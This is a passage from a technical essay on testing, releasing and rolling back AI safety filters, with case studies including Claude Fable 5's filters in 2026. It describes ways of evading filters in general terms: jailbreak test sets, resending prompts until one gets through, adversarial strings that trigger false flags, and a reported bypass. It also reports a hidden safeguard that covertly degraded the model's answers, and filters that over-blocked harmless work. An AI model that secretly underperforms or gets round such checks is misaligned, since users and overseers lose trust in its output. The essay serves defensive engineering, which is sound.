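The sum runs over the training examples. The β term keeps the new version closest to the old one where the old one was right, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. In their test with two training runs of the same image classifier, negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of cases, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Ghiani and colleagues used the same method for malware and roughly halved the regressions. The method needs the old version's outputs on the training data, so an operator should keep the old filter working.

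### Sangfor's release gate

Ming and colleagues describe a test that decides what happens to each new version of Sangfor's filter, based on its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A version goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any threat from an earlier round. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, it goes back for new training data. Any other version gets a second stage of training and is tested again.

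A written rule like this keeps a busy team from talking itself into a release. It also covers old threats, which a team rushing to fix a new one could easily forget. But it has several gaps, some of which are visible in the published scores.

| Test set | Covered by the gate | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | From v1 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.11 | 95.56 | 95.23 | 96.41 | 96.24 |
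| Mathematical notation | From v6 | 57.95 | 57.40 | 62.85 | 64.69 | 66.61 | 68.67 | 97.00 |
| LogicBreak | No | 71.47 | 78.20 | 70.80 | 74.69 | 74.21 | 77.30 | 92.36 |
| OpenAIM | No | 77.00 | 77.32 | 78.17 | 77.75 | 73.76 | 76.95 | 76.76 |

LogicBreak consists of 500 attacks that express harmful requests in symbolic logic. When Sangfor taught version 2 to recognize false territorial claims, the LogicBreak score fell from 78.20 to 70.80. The set has no harmless prompts, so F1 depends only on the share of attacks caught, *r*:

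F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r*), so *r* = F1 / (2 − F1)

The filter caught about 274 of the attacks, down from about 321. A loss of this size on an earlier threat would have stopped the release, but Sangfor had not yet trained the filter on this kind of attack, so the gate didn't cover it. The score recovered only partly until version 6, when Sangfor trained the filter on requests in mathematical notation.

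The filter's score on OpenAIM, a public test set from OpenAI's early moderation work, fell from 77.75 to 73.76 at version 4. The gate didn't cover OpenAIM, but it would have allowed a drop of this size, and the next round recovered most of the loss. Sangfor monitors OpenAIM and five other public sets. It could also set limits for them, because an operator needs to know when an update for gambling content has changed how the filter classifies hate speech.

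The second stage of training can make the same problem worse. Version 5 first scored 93.46 on role play, just too low to pass the gate. The repair raised this to 98.44 and improved the scores on all four earlier threats. But on requests in mathematical notation, which the filter had not yet learned, the score dropped from 73.19 to 68.67. This was still slightly better than version 4, the filter users already had, but the repair had erased more than two thirds of an improvement that the gate did not measure.

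F1 is also the wrong measure for a gate, because it combines missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones into a single score. Sangfor's original filter scored 84 on role play despite a false positive rate of 66.87%. That version would have failed the gate, but a filter that blocks too many harmless requests can still pass. On the role-play set, which has 1,260 harmful and 643 harmless requests, a filter could score 95 while catching every harmful request but blocking 132 harmless ones (over 20%), or while blocking no harmless requests but missing about 9.5% of the harmful ones.

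When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to Uber's policy, wrongful blocks more than doubled, but F1 fell only from 95.8 to 95.0. A gate should therefore have separate limits for the catch rate and the share of safe content allowed, which Artificial Analysis reports separately.

Some of Sangfor's test sets are too small to support the scores. The set for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful and 56 harmless cases. Version 3 scored 99.21 on it, which works out to 126 harmful cases caught and no harmless ones blocked. But with 56 harmless cases, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 5%.

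The gate also compares each version only with the one just before it. A filter's score on a threat could fall from 95 to 70 over five rounds, five points at a time, without any release breaking the rule. Sangfor's filter has avoided this so far. Its score on classical Chinese slipped by 1.4 points over three rounds, then recovered most of the loss. A simple safeguard is to compare each version with the best earlier one, as researchers usually do when they measure how much a model has forgotten. A fixed minimum score for each threat would also work.

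### Keeping the test honest

People can also get a wrong result from a test because of how they use it, which is why Pal and colleagues keep variants of one attack together at Uber.

Suppose an attacker sends the tutoring service 200 versions of one jailbreak. If the service trains on a random 100 and tests on the rest, the new filter may catch 99 of the 100 by recognizing a phrase that they all share. The test would show a 99% catch rate but cover only one attack. Generated test data has the same weakness. In Uber's public benchmark, 582 of 2,076 messages came from templates with blanks to fill in, and about 17% were repeats, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Keeping all messages from a template in the same set would avoid this. Uber also limits how many examples come from any one source, which keeps a single persistent user from dominating the test.

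Uber tests each change on three sets of examples that were not used to make it. One contains clear-cut cases that every version must get right, another contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the last is a sample of real traffic. A change must meet the limits on all three, so a large gain on attacks can't make up for new mistakes in ordinary conversations. The limits cover speed and reliability as well as the two kinds of error.

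At Uber, an independent human reviewer must approve each policy change before it goes live. Uber also bars the program that proposes changes from relabelling cases, which matters just as much. If the new filter blocks a lesson on gas attacks in the First World War, the quickest way to improve its score is to relabel the lesson as harmful. This can happen without dishonesty, since borderline cases are easy to reinterpret when a deadline is close. Testers should still correct labels that are wrong. They can ask somebody who doesn't know how either filter judged the case to check the label, then score both filters again with the corrected label.

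Repeated attempts weaken a test too. If a bad filter has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. The test becomes even weaker if the developers study the failures between attempts, because they will start to fit the filter to the test. Once they have seen the test cases, the developers should move them into the training data and use new ones for the next release.

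### Testing the filter, model and fallback together

Users deal with the whole service, and a filter that catches more harmful requests can still make that service less safe. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests. The old filter catches 950, and the base model refuses 30 of the 50 that get through, so 20 succeed. The new filter catches 960, but the base model is more likely to answer the 40 it misses. The model refuses only 10 of those, so 30 harmful requests succeed, 50% more than before, even though the filter misses 20% fewer.

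If the service uses fallback, the less capable model receives everything the filter flags, and it may be easier to jailbreak. If it gives harmful answers to 2% of the flagged requests, it adds about 19 harmful answers in either case, which nearly doubles the total under the old filter. A test of the filter alone would miss these answers. Harmless requests need checking too, because the fallback model may give a wrongly flagged student a good answer or a useless one. If fallback continues for later messages, the test should use whole conversations.

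The parts also affect one another in ways that separate tests can't predict. Ma and colleagues found that 55% of the model updates they studied helped some prompts and hurt others on the same task. In one update, accuracy with the simplest prompt fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while accuracy with a prompt that included examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. A filter that reads its policy at run time also combines a model with a prompt, so the wording that worked best with the old model may not be the best with the new one.

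Changes in format can cause failures even when a filter's judgement is sound. Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of following instructions. The successor scored 3.9 points lower under strict marking, but only 0.04 lower under marking that tolerated small differences in format. If a filter starts to write "This is unsafe" where the surrounding software expects "unsafe", the software may let the request through or block it, depending on how it was programmed, so testers should check which it does.

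The software may also block requests before the filter classifies them. At Uber, 2.1% of the prompts sent to the filter exceed a length limit, and the system rejects them without classifying them. Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% in production, which presumably leaves out these rejections, even though the users who wrote the long prompts were also blocked.

Speed needs testing at realistic traffic levels. On a single processor, the slowest 1% of calls to Uber's filter took at least 77 milliseconds at 5 requests a second, and at least 104 milliseconds at 50. A test that sends one prompt at a time would not show this slowdown.

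*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a small, frozen set of important tasks and past failures, and rerunning it automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the documents the system relies on change significantly. The wording of an answer may change, but a weakened refusal or a new leak of private information counts as a failure. For the tutoring service, a new filter, threshold or fallback model should trigger the same tests. It helps to change one part at a time, so testers know which part caused a failure, and then to test the exact combination that will go live.

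### A checklist for the tutoring service

The marks below assume that the service should block fewer than 0.1% of harmless prompts and at least 95% of each known type of attack. A service that handles more dangerous subjects would need a higher catch rate, and its operators might accept more false positives to get it. Tests on stored examples can't show how well a filter will work against attackers who adapt to it, or on traffic that has changed since the testers collected the examples.

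| Test | What to run | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A new threshold chosen on 20,000 recent harmless prompts | 0.1% of these prompts score above it |
| False positives | Another 20,000 harmless prompts from real traffic | At most 12 blocked |
| The failure that prompted the update | At least 300 independent examples kept out of training, plus matching harmless ones | At most 8 harmful examples missed, and no significant rise in harmless ones blocked |
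| Old filter against new | The same harmless and harmful prompts through both, with changed verdicts rerun if they can vary | No significant rise in either error rate, overall or in any subject, and a person has read every new mistake |
| Past failures | Every confirmed jailbreak and wrongful block, with variants | No serious failure returns |
| Earlier threats and topics outside the update | A separate test set for each | Each error rate within one percentage point of the best earlier version |
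| Whole service | Full conversations through the filter, base model and fallback | No more harmful answers than before, and harmless requests sent to fallback still get useful answers |
| Speed and format | Peak traffic, very long prompts and unreadable verdicts | 99% of verdicts arrive within the time limit, and the software handles the rest as planned |
| Independence | The record of labels, attempts and approvals | Whoever proposed the change has neither altered a label nor approved the release |

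## Releasing the new version, watching it and taking it back

A filter can pass every test on the checklist and still make mistakes on live traffic, because students ask about things that nobody put in a test set. The tutoring service can limit the damage by applying the new filter to only a few users at first and keeping the old one ready to restore. Suppose the service handles a million requests a day and its current filter blocks 0.05% of them, or about 500. Anthropic measured the same rate in its shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

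### Scoring live traffic without acting on it

In a shadow run, both filters score the same live requests, but only the old filter's verdicts take effect, so a mistake in the new one blocks nobody. In *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an article for engineers, Pan recommends studying the filters' disagreements before switching to the new one. If each filter blocks 500 requests a day, including 250 that both block, they disagree on 500 requests, which take about eight hours to read at a minute each.

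A shadow run misses some problems, some of which only show up once the new filter starts blocking requests. When the old filter blocks a request, the base model doesn't answer, so the new filter has no answer to check. Users also don't see the new filter's verdicts, so they can't react to them. A student who would have rephrased a blocked question five times counts as one block.

### Widening the release

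In a staged release, the new filter is applied to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then half. The service should assign whole accounts or schools to a filter. If it assigned each request at random, an attacker could resend a jailbreak until it reached the weaker filter, and a student could get different verdicts on the same question.

Users who still have the old filter serve as a comparison group. In the week before a chemistry exam, blocks may rise because more students ask about explosives. If blocks rise equally under both filters, the new filter is probably not the cause. Attackers can also cause blocks on purpose. Pan cites research in which strings of about 30 characters, hidden in a shared prompt template, made Llama Guard 3 wrongly flag over 97% of the requests that contained them.

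### How many requests it takes to notice a problem

With 10% of users on the new filter, the trial covers 100,000 requests a day. At the normal rate, about 50 of them are blocked. If the new filter doubles that rate, about 100 are blocked. A count of 50 varies by about 7 (its square root) by chance alone, so a doubling stands out. An alarm set at 70 blocks would go off by chance on fewer than one day in a hundred and would almost never miss a doubling, but it would usually miss a 20% rise, to 60 blocks.

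Now suppose that chemistry students send 1% of the requests. The trial then includes only 1,000 of theirs a day, with 0.5 blocks expected at the normal rate and 1 after a doubling. If the expected number is μ, the chance of exactly *k* blocks is

P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

The chance of a day with no blocks is 61% at the normal rate and 37% if the rate doubles, so a day without blocks is very weak evidence that the rate hasn't doubled. An alarm set at three blocks a day would go off by chance on 1.4% of days but would catch a doubling on only 8%. It works better for severe failures. If the filter blocked chemistry students ten times as often as before, the alarm would go off on about 88% of days.

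To reliably notice a doubling in a group's block rate, the service needs enough requests from the group to expect about 10 blocks at the normal rate. An alarm set at 16 blocks then has about a 5% chance of going off by mistake and an 84% chance of catching a doubling. At a normal block rate of 0.05%, 10 blocks take 20,000 requests. Collecting those would take 20 days with a tenth of the chemistry students in the trial, but only four with half of them. A service worried about a particular group should therefore put a larger share of that group in the trial.

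These calculations treat every block as a separate event, so one student who keeps resending the same question can set off an alarm alone. To prevent this, the service should count each user at most once a day. Complaints are a poor substitute for counting blocks because, as Pan points out, blocked users tend to rephrase, retry or leave. Users also can't report a block they don't know about, which is one reason to welcome Anthropic's move from hidden to visible safeguards on Fable 5.

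Even a company with heavy traffic can miss a problem that affects only some customers. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, sells a service that detects bots (automated visitors). According to Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026), the company began investigating two detection rules on May 5 because they were matching traffic unexpectedly. It later found that the problem had started before April 1, more than a month earlier.

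### Harmful requests that get through

A wrongful block leaves a record, but a harmful request that the new filter misses triggers no alert, and its sender has no reason to complain.

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a day's trial of 100,000 requests includes about 10 harmful ones. An old filter that catches 95% of them blocks 9.5 on average. A new filter that catches only 90% misses twice as many. But if both filters also block an average of 40.5 harmless requests, total blocks fall only from 50 to 49.5, and no alarm based on the block rate could detect that. A larger fall would be ambiguous, because the block rate also falls when a filter blocks fewer harmless requests.

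Reading a random sample of allowed requests is an inefficient way to find harmful ones that the filter missed. About one in 100,000 requests that this new filter allows is harmful, so someone who reads 1,000 has about a 1% chance of finding one. The service can find more with the same effort by keeping the old filter in a shadow run after the release and reading the requests that only the old filter would have blocked. This finds harmful requests that the update has started to let through, but not those that both filters miss. To find those, the service could have a stronger model review allowed requests that scored just below the threshold, much as Uber uses one to look for unreported errors.

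The service can also send a few known jailbreaks through the live system every hour from test accounts. If one that the filter used to block gets through, something has broken. The check is fast and takes little compute, but it doesn't test the filter against new attacks.

### A rule for going back

The team should decide before the release which results would make it go back to the old filter, because after weeks of work on an update it will easily find reasons to dismiss a bad number. The table gives a possible plan for a service that handles a million requests a day, with alarm levels based on the normal rate of 0.05%.

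| Stage | Users on the new filter | Length | Blocks at the normal rate | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | None | 7 days | About 500 a day, recorded only | Readers find a serious new mistake |
| Small trial | 1% | 1 day | 5 | There are 12 or more |
| Larger trial | 10% | 2 days | 50 a day | There are 70 or more on either day |
| Half the users | 50% | 4 days | 250 a day, and 10 over the four days in a group with 1% of traffic | There are 300 or more on any day, or 16 or more in such a group |
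| Full release | 100% | Old filter stays in a shadow run for 14 days | 500 a day | A known jailbreak gets through again |

The small trial would catch a doubling only about 30% of the time. It is mainly meant to reveal severe failures, such as a filter that blocks everything. A service that checks many groups at the half-way stage should expect some false alarms and have somebody read the blocked requests before it returns to the previous version. A known jailbreak that starts working again is a reason to return to the previous version at any stage.

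One person on duty should have the authority to restore the old filter without calling a meeting. The team should store the old weights, policy text and threshold as one package, because the new threshold may be badly wrong for the old filter. The old filter also has to be running or quick to start, and the team should practise switching back to it.

Rolling back the new filter restores the weakness it was supposed to fix, so a partial rollback may be better. If the new filter blocks too many chemistry questions, the service can return chemistry classes to the old one and leave everyone else on the new one. If the new filter misses old jailbreaks, the service can run both and block whatever either of them flags. This catches at least as much as the better of the two, but it also blocks every harmless prompt that either filter would block. In the earlier example with 10,000 harmless prompts,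 the combination would block 75, compared with 50 for the old filter and 40 for the new one.

A repaired filter should go through the stages again. Cloudflare switched off its misfiring bot rules for all customers, watched the system over a weekend, and then turned them back on gradually.

### When the filter itself stops working

A filter can run out of memory, lose its connection or take too long to answer. The software around it then either lets requests through unchecked (failing open) or blocks them all (failing closed). Pan argues that most teams never choose between the two, so the outcome depends on how somebody happened to write the error handling. Pan describes one pattern in which every request fails for 40 minutes, even though the base model works all night, because the filter timed out and the software treated each timeout as a refusal.

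If OpenAI's moderation service can't complete a check, the developer may receive an error instead of scores. OpenAI leaves it to the developer's application to handle that error. OpenAI's sample code stops with an error before it reads a verdict, so an application that copies the code will fail closed, perhaps without the developer realizing it.

A customer can't always tell whether a failing filter is letting requests through or blocking them. Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reports intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection on October 27, 2026. In its first two notices, three minutes apart, Cloudflare did not state which was happening. A tutoring service that relied on the product would have needed to know whether students were unprotected or locked out. Intermittent failures are also hard to test for, because a single test prompt may happen to get checked, while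 an attacker can keep resending a request until it gets through.

Failing closed makes the whole service less reliable, because it goes down whenever the filter does. If the base model and the filter each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are working at the same time only about 99.8% of the time, which doubles the expected downtime from 43 to 86 minutes a month. Failing open for 43 minutes a month would leave about 30,000 of the tutoring service's requests unchecked, including perhaps three harmful ones. That estimate holds only if attackers can't choose when the filter fails. If very long prompts make the filter time out, an attacker can turn it off whenever they want.

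There are also options between failing open and failing closed. Pan suggests switching to a check that takes less compute, such as a smaller classifier, and choosing separately for each part of a product. The tutoring service might fail closed for open-ended chat and fail open for a tool that only checks spelling. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes rules under which the company's systems try to "fail stale", meaning they keep using the last configuration that worked. They fail open or closed only if there is none. For a safety filter, this would mean keeping the old version running if the new one fails to load. It doesn't help if the filter's server is down.

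A filter failure is hardest to notice when it produces a score that looks valid. During an outage in November 2025, one version of Cloudflare's software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which meant "bot", so customers who blocked bots turned away many real people. On most safety filters, a score of zero means "harmless", so the same fault would let every request through, and the logs would record a successful check each time. An alarm for long runs of identical scores would catch this.

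### Two data files that went out too fast

That outage and another at CrowdStrike, a security company, both began with a small file that each company sent out widely and quickly to keep up with attackers.

CrowdStrike makes a program that watches computers for signs of attack. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Its frequent updates to detection rules skipped those stages. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers.

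CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that had 21 fields, although the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the mismatch did no harm in testing or in the first four releases. The new rule required a specific value in that field, and the program crashed when it tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. The company's automated checker had approved the rule because it was also designed for 21 values.

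CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this protected only computers that had not yet received it. Ten days later, about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online. The company then began releasing detection rules in stages too, with a waiting period after each stage, and let customers control when they received them.

Cloudflare's bot detector reads a file of traits it uses to recognize bots. The company regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). On November 18, a change to a database filled the file with duplicates and pushed it over a limit of 200 traits. The software that handled customers' traffic crashed, and many websites showed errors for about three hours. At first only part of the database had changed, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's engineers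 initially suspected an attack. They ended the main outage by stopping new files and restoring an earlier one.

Both companies released program code more carefully than data files, even though a data file could stop the program from working. It is easy to make the same mistake with a filter's threshold and policy text. Someone who types 0.08 instead of 0.8 may block a large share of a school's questions within seconds. Edits like these should go through the same stages as new weights. Releasing in stages needn't be slow. Cloudflare now releases changes to one of its main systems to free customers first, and in one week it started more than 50 such releases.

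The comparison works better for software failures, such as a filter returning verdicts that other programs can't read, than for errors of judgement. A crash is obvious, and Cloudflare's automated tests detected the outage three minutes after it began. A filter that wrongly blocks chemistry questions keeps running normally, and the operator may need 20,000 requests from chemistry students to notice the problem. Recovery is easier when the filter runs on the operator's own servers, because the operator can restore the old version in one place, but this doesn't undo harmful answers that people have already read.

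Staging is also riskier when the update closes a jailbreak, because an attacker whose account is still on the old filter can keep using it until the release is complete. The plan in the table takes two weeks to reach everyone, which is reasonable for most of a tutoring service's updates. If a jailbreak gets the model to give detailed help with weapons, the operator may do better to release the fix to everyone after a few hours in a shadow run, accept more false positives, and reduce them in later staged updates.

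### Version numbers and silent changes

An operator can't roll out an update in stages if it doesn't know about the update. Anyone who relies on another company's filter may face this problem, and the Perspective API showed how large the effect can be. Jigsaw, a part of Google, launched this free service in 2017 to score the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Researchers used it to compare language models, often reusing scores from earlier studies.

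Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested whether those old scores still held. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that its makers had scored before September 2020. The number of openings scoring above 0.5, the usual cut-off for toxic text, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% drop, though its counts give 46%. Only 232 openings changed from non-toxic to toxic. A website that blocked such texts at 0.5 would have blocked about half as many in 2023 without changing anything.

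Some of the drop may have occurred because the collection's makers deliberately included many sentences with high scores, some of which the old version had probably overrated. That explanation is less likely for a second result. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public comparison that was about six months old. On the main measure, the scores of 13 models changed, which moved 24 models to a different rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, though its share of toxic answers fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

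Jigsaw retrained Perspective to correct weaknesses and biases, so the study does not establish that the newer scores were worse. The harm came from changing the scores without telling the people who relied on them. Jigsaw announced updates through a mailing group but warned that it could not announce every one. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and criticizes its lack of fixed versions and change logs. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service. After it closes, nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can keep studying how Perspective behaved.

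Current hosted filters offer more control, but a version number can refer to different things. OpenAI's version dates refer to the moderation model itself, and the dated version developers can request is from September 26, 2024. When OpenAI introduced the model, it promised scores that would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models", which is weaker than promising that a threshold will keep working.

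At Amazon, a guardrail's version number covers the customer's own settings. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* defines a version as a snapshot that a customer takes of a working draft. Customers can compare versions and switch between them, which makes it easy to undo a bad edit. AWS's *Create a version of a guardrail* explains how to add a description, where customers can record why they made the change. But AWS does not promise in this documentation to freeze the models behind the settings, so version 3 of a guardrail could start to behave differently if AWS changed those models.

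Microsoft labels versions of the programming interface to its filter, Azure AI Content Safety, by date. In October 2024, it announced that it would stop supporting all but three versions. The notice gave the deadline as January 28, 2024, presumably a misprint for 2025. Staying on one version of the interface keeps an application's requests working, but doesn't by itself guarantee that the classifier will give the same scores.

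Even a model name that includes a date may not always refer to the same version. In May 2025, Google released a new preview of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the settings for its safety filters appeared to stop working. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports that Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, noticed this while working on a platform for victims. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, one participant complained that Google had silently redirected a name containing an earlier preview's date to the new model. The same person conceded that Google's terms for previews technically allowed this. These are developers' accounts of a change to a whole model, so they are limited evidence about separate filters. Still, a customer should check what a provider has promised before relying on a date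 in a model's name.

Staying on a fixed version also has a drawback, because an old filter misses new jailbreaks. The tutoring service could use the dated version in production, test the latest one in a shadow run, and switch when the results are good enough. It should also number its own releases, record the number with every verdict, and show it in the message that a blocked student sees, so that when a teacher complains, the service knows which filter to test.

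A hosted filter can change without notice, so the tutoring service could send it the same 1,000 stored texts every night. If many scores change from one night to the next, the provider has probably changed something, and the service should check its threshold before the students log in. This adapts a recommendation from Pozzobon and colleagues, who advise the organizers of public comparisons to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model.

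## A case followed through, the filters of Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 several times in the model's first months and publicly explained most of the changes. Its announcements and system cards include some measurements of what each change did, but they leave gaps that make it harder to judge whether an update went well.

### A deliberately broad launch

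Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The system card lists new filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for distillation (copying a model by training another one on its answers) and for work that speeds up the development of frontier AI. If a filter flagged a cybersecurity or biology question in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice.

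Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with a false positive rate per request. If every session had 20 requests and each request were equally likely to trigger a filter, a fallback in 5% of sessions would mean that the filters flagged about 0.26% of requests. That is roughly five times the rate in Anthropic's shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

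Anthropic intended many of these flags. It divides cybersecurity requests into benign ones, ambiguous ones that might be for defence, and clearly harmful ones. Its filters are supposed to block the ambiguous and harmful requests, plus a safety margin of probably benign ones. For Fable 5, the company made that margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

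A standard cost calculation explains why a more dangerous model needs a larger margin. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 0.01%. Fallback also makes a larger margin easier to justify, because users lose less when an older model answers than when they get no answer, which makes *C* smaller.

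The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose that harmful requests normally score at least 0.7 and that a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, some harmful requests get through. With a threshold of 0.4, the jailbreak lets through only requests that used to score between 0.4 and 0.6, and those were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. The margin helps much less against a jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.5, which would get many harmful requests past either threshold.

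Users soon posted harmless questions that had triggered the filters. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, described the cybersecurity and biology filters as apparently quite sensitive and frustrating, but defensible because Anthropic was entitled to restrict its model and told users when it did so. It criticized the filter for AI development more harshly.

### Hidden safeguards, withdrawn within days

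That filter originally gave users no notice when it was triggered. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the first version of the system card, which described "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialized chips. The model would still answer, but less helpfully than it could.

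Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. It worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards, although it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a written prohibition does little to stop people willing to break it. The company estimated that the restriction would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

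Fortune reports that critics saw a breach of the basic expectation that a tool will either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. The low percentage doesn't fully answer this complaint, because even people whose requests never triggered the filter had reason to doubt their results. Someone who got poor training code from Fable 5 could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or a filter had intervened. A researcher might then abandon a good method because the model had implemented it badly.

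By June 11, Anthropic had changed course. The revised system card describes a filter that sends these requests to an Opus model, as the other new filters do. The company apologized in a statement to Wired, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Notifying users doesn't address his objection to restricting such work at all.

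Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so keeping it robust would mean more false positives for a time. An attacker who sees a notice after each failed attempt can keep changing the wording until the notice disappears. If the filter is hidden, the attacker has to work out from the answer itself whether it was restricted, which takes longer and requires expertise. The operator of a visible filter can compensate with a larger safety margin, but the filter then flags more legitimate requests.

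This argument is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unclear. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden version, so it doesn't show how many more harmless requests the visible one blocked. An operator in the same position could count flags before and after the switch and have someone read a sample from each period. It could also keep the notice brief, because users need to know that a filter intervened but not its score.

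### The bypass in June and the return in July

The export controls came on June 12, a day after the revised system card. In the Amazon report that prompted them, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because it had only reached into the safety margin and had involved routine defensive work. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

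The comparison is good evidence that these particular answers gave an attacker little new. It is weaker evidence about what someone could have got from the same bypass with more effort, because it covers only the examples in the report. Anthropic also had a strong interest in the result because its newest models were off the market, but it shared the evidence with the government and Amazon, who reviewed it with the company.

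Anthropic trained a new filter anyway. The filter missed the reported technique in fewer than 1% of cases, and the company expected the model's answers in those cases to be too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests but did not say how many more.

By Anthropic's own account, the update blocked something close to harmless and made the filter less accurate on everyday programming requests. That looks like a poor trade judged only by the two error rates, but the company was also trying to restore access for all its customers, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. A filter update can be sensible for reasons that error rates don't measure, but the operator should then record those reasons so that nobody later assumes the stricter setting was technically necessary.

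After the model returned on July 1, some users thought it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous developer, reports that the model's weights were the same and that an outside benchmarking group needed only a day to trace the apparent decline to a filter, which was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This account is secondhand, but it fits Anthropic's warning about coding requests. paddo says the filter did this "quietly", whereas Anthropic had promised to notify users. Both could be true if people missed the notices because they left the model working alone and looked only at the finished code.

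A small rise in the flag rate can make a coding model seem worse. Suppose an automated debugging job takes 100 steps and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If the flags are independent, about 10% of jobs contain at least one. If the rate rises to 0.3%, about 26% do. Later steps may also stay with the fallback model for a while, so one flag can lower the quality of much of the job. An operator whose users run long tasks should therefore measure the share of jobs, as well as requests, that a filter interrupts.

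Anthropic also made new bypasses easier to report by opening a program on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. It began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, and started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

### The biology update in August

Biology users had to wait longer for the blocking to ease. Anthropic had blocked nearly the whole subject because harmful and beneficial research often involve the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine also requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A filter that reacts to toxins and pathogens will therefore block medical research along with weapons work. Anthropic also judged that Fable 5 could significantly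 help someone develop a biological weapon.

The August 7 update allowed many more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might cause a symptom. The rewritten policy described harmless uses in detail, and the retrained filter produced about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, which by then was Opus 5, a newer model than the one used at launch.

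The announced 85% cut in biology fallbacks does not show whether the new filter catches as many harmful requests as the old one. Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, 990 on harmless requests and 10 on harmful ones. An 85% cut leaves 150. If the new filter still catches all 10 harmful requests, the other 140 fallbacks are on harmless ones, and the update is a clear improvement. If it catches only 5, then 145 fallbacks are on harmless requests, and half of the harmful requests now reach the stronger model.

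Anthropic verified that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both beneficial and harmful uses. But it gave no false negative rate, so readers can't tell whether "generally" means 99% of such requests or 90%, or whether the old filter caught a larger share.

The reduction also combines a gain in accuracy with accepting more risk in return for fewer blocks. Anthropic says the filter became better at telling harmless questions from ambiguous ones, and its diagram of the update shows the boundary moving into what had been the safety margin. Comparing the old and new filters at the same catch rate would separate the two effects.

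None of this makes the update a mistake. A margin wide enough to cover questions about blood tests kept many people from getting a useful answer, and Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to narrow it. The published evidence supports the claim that those people now see fewer blocks, but it doesn't establish how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up.

### The September release

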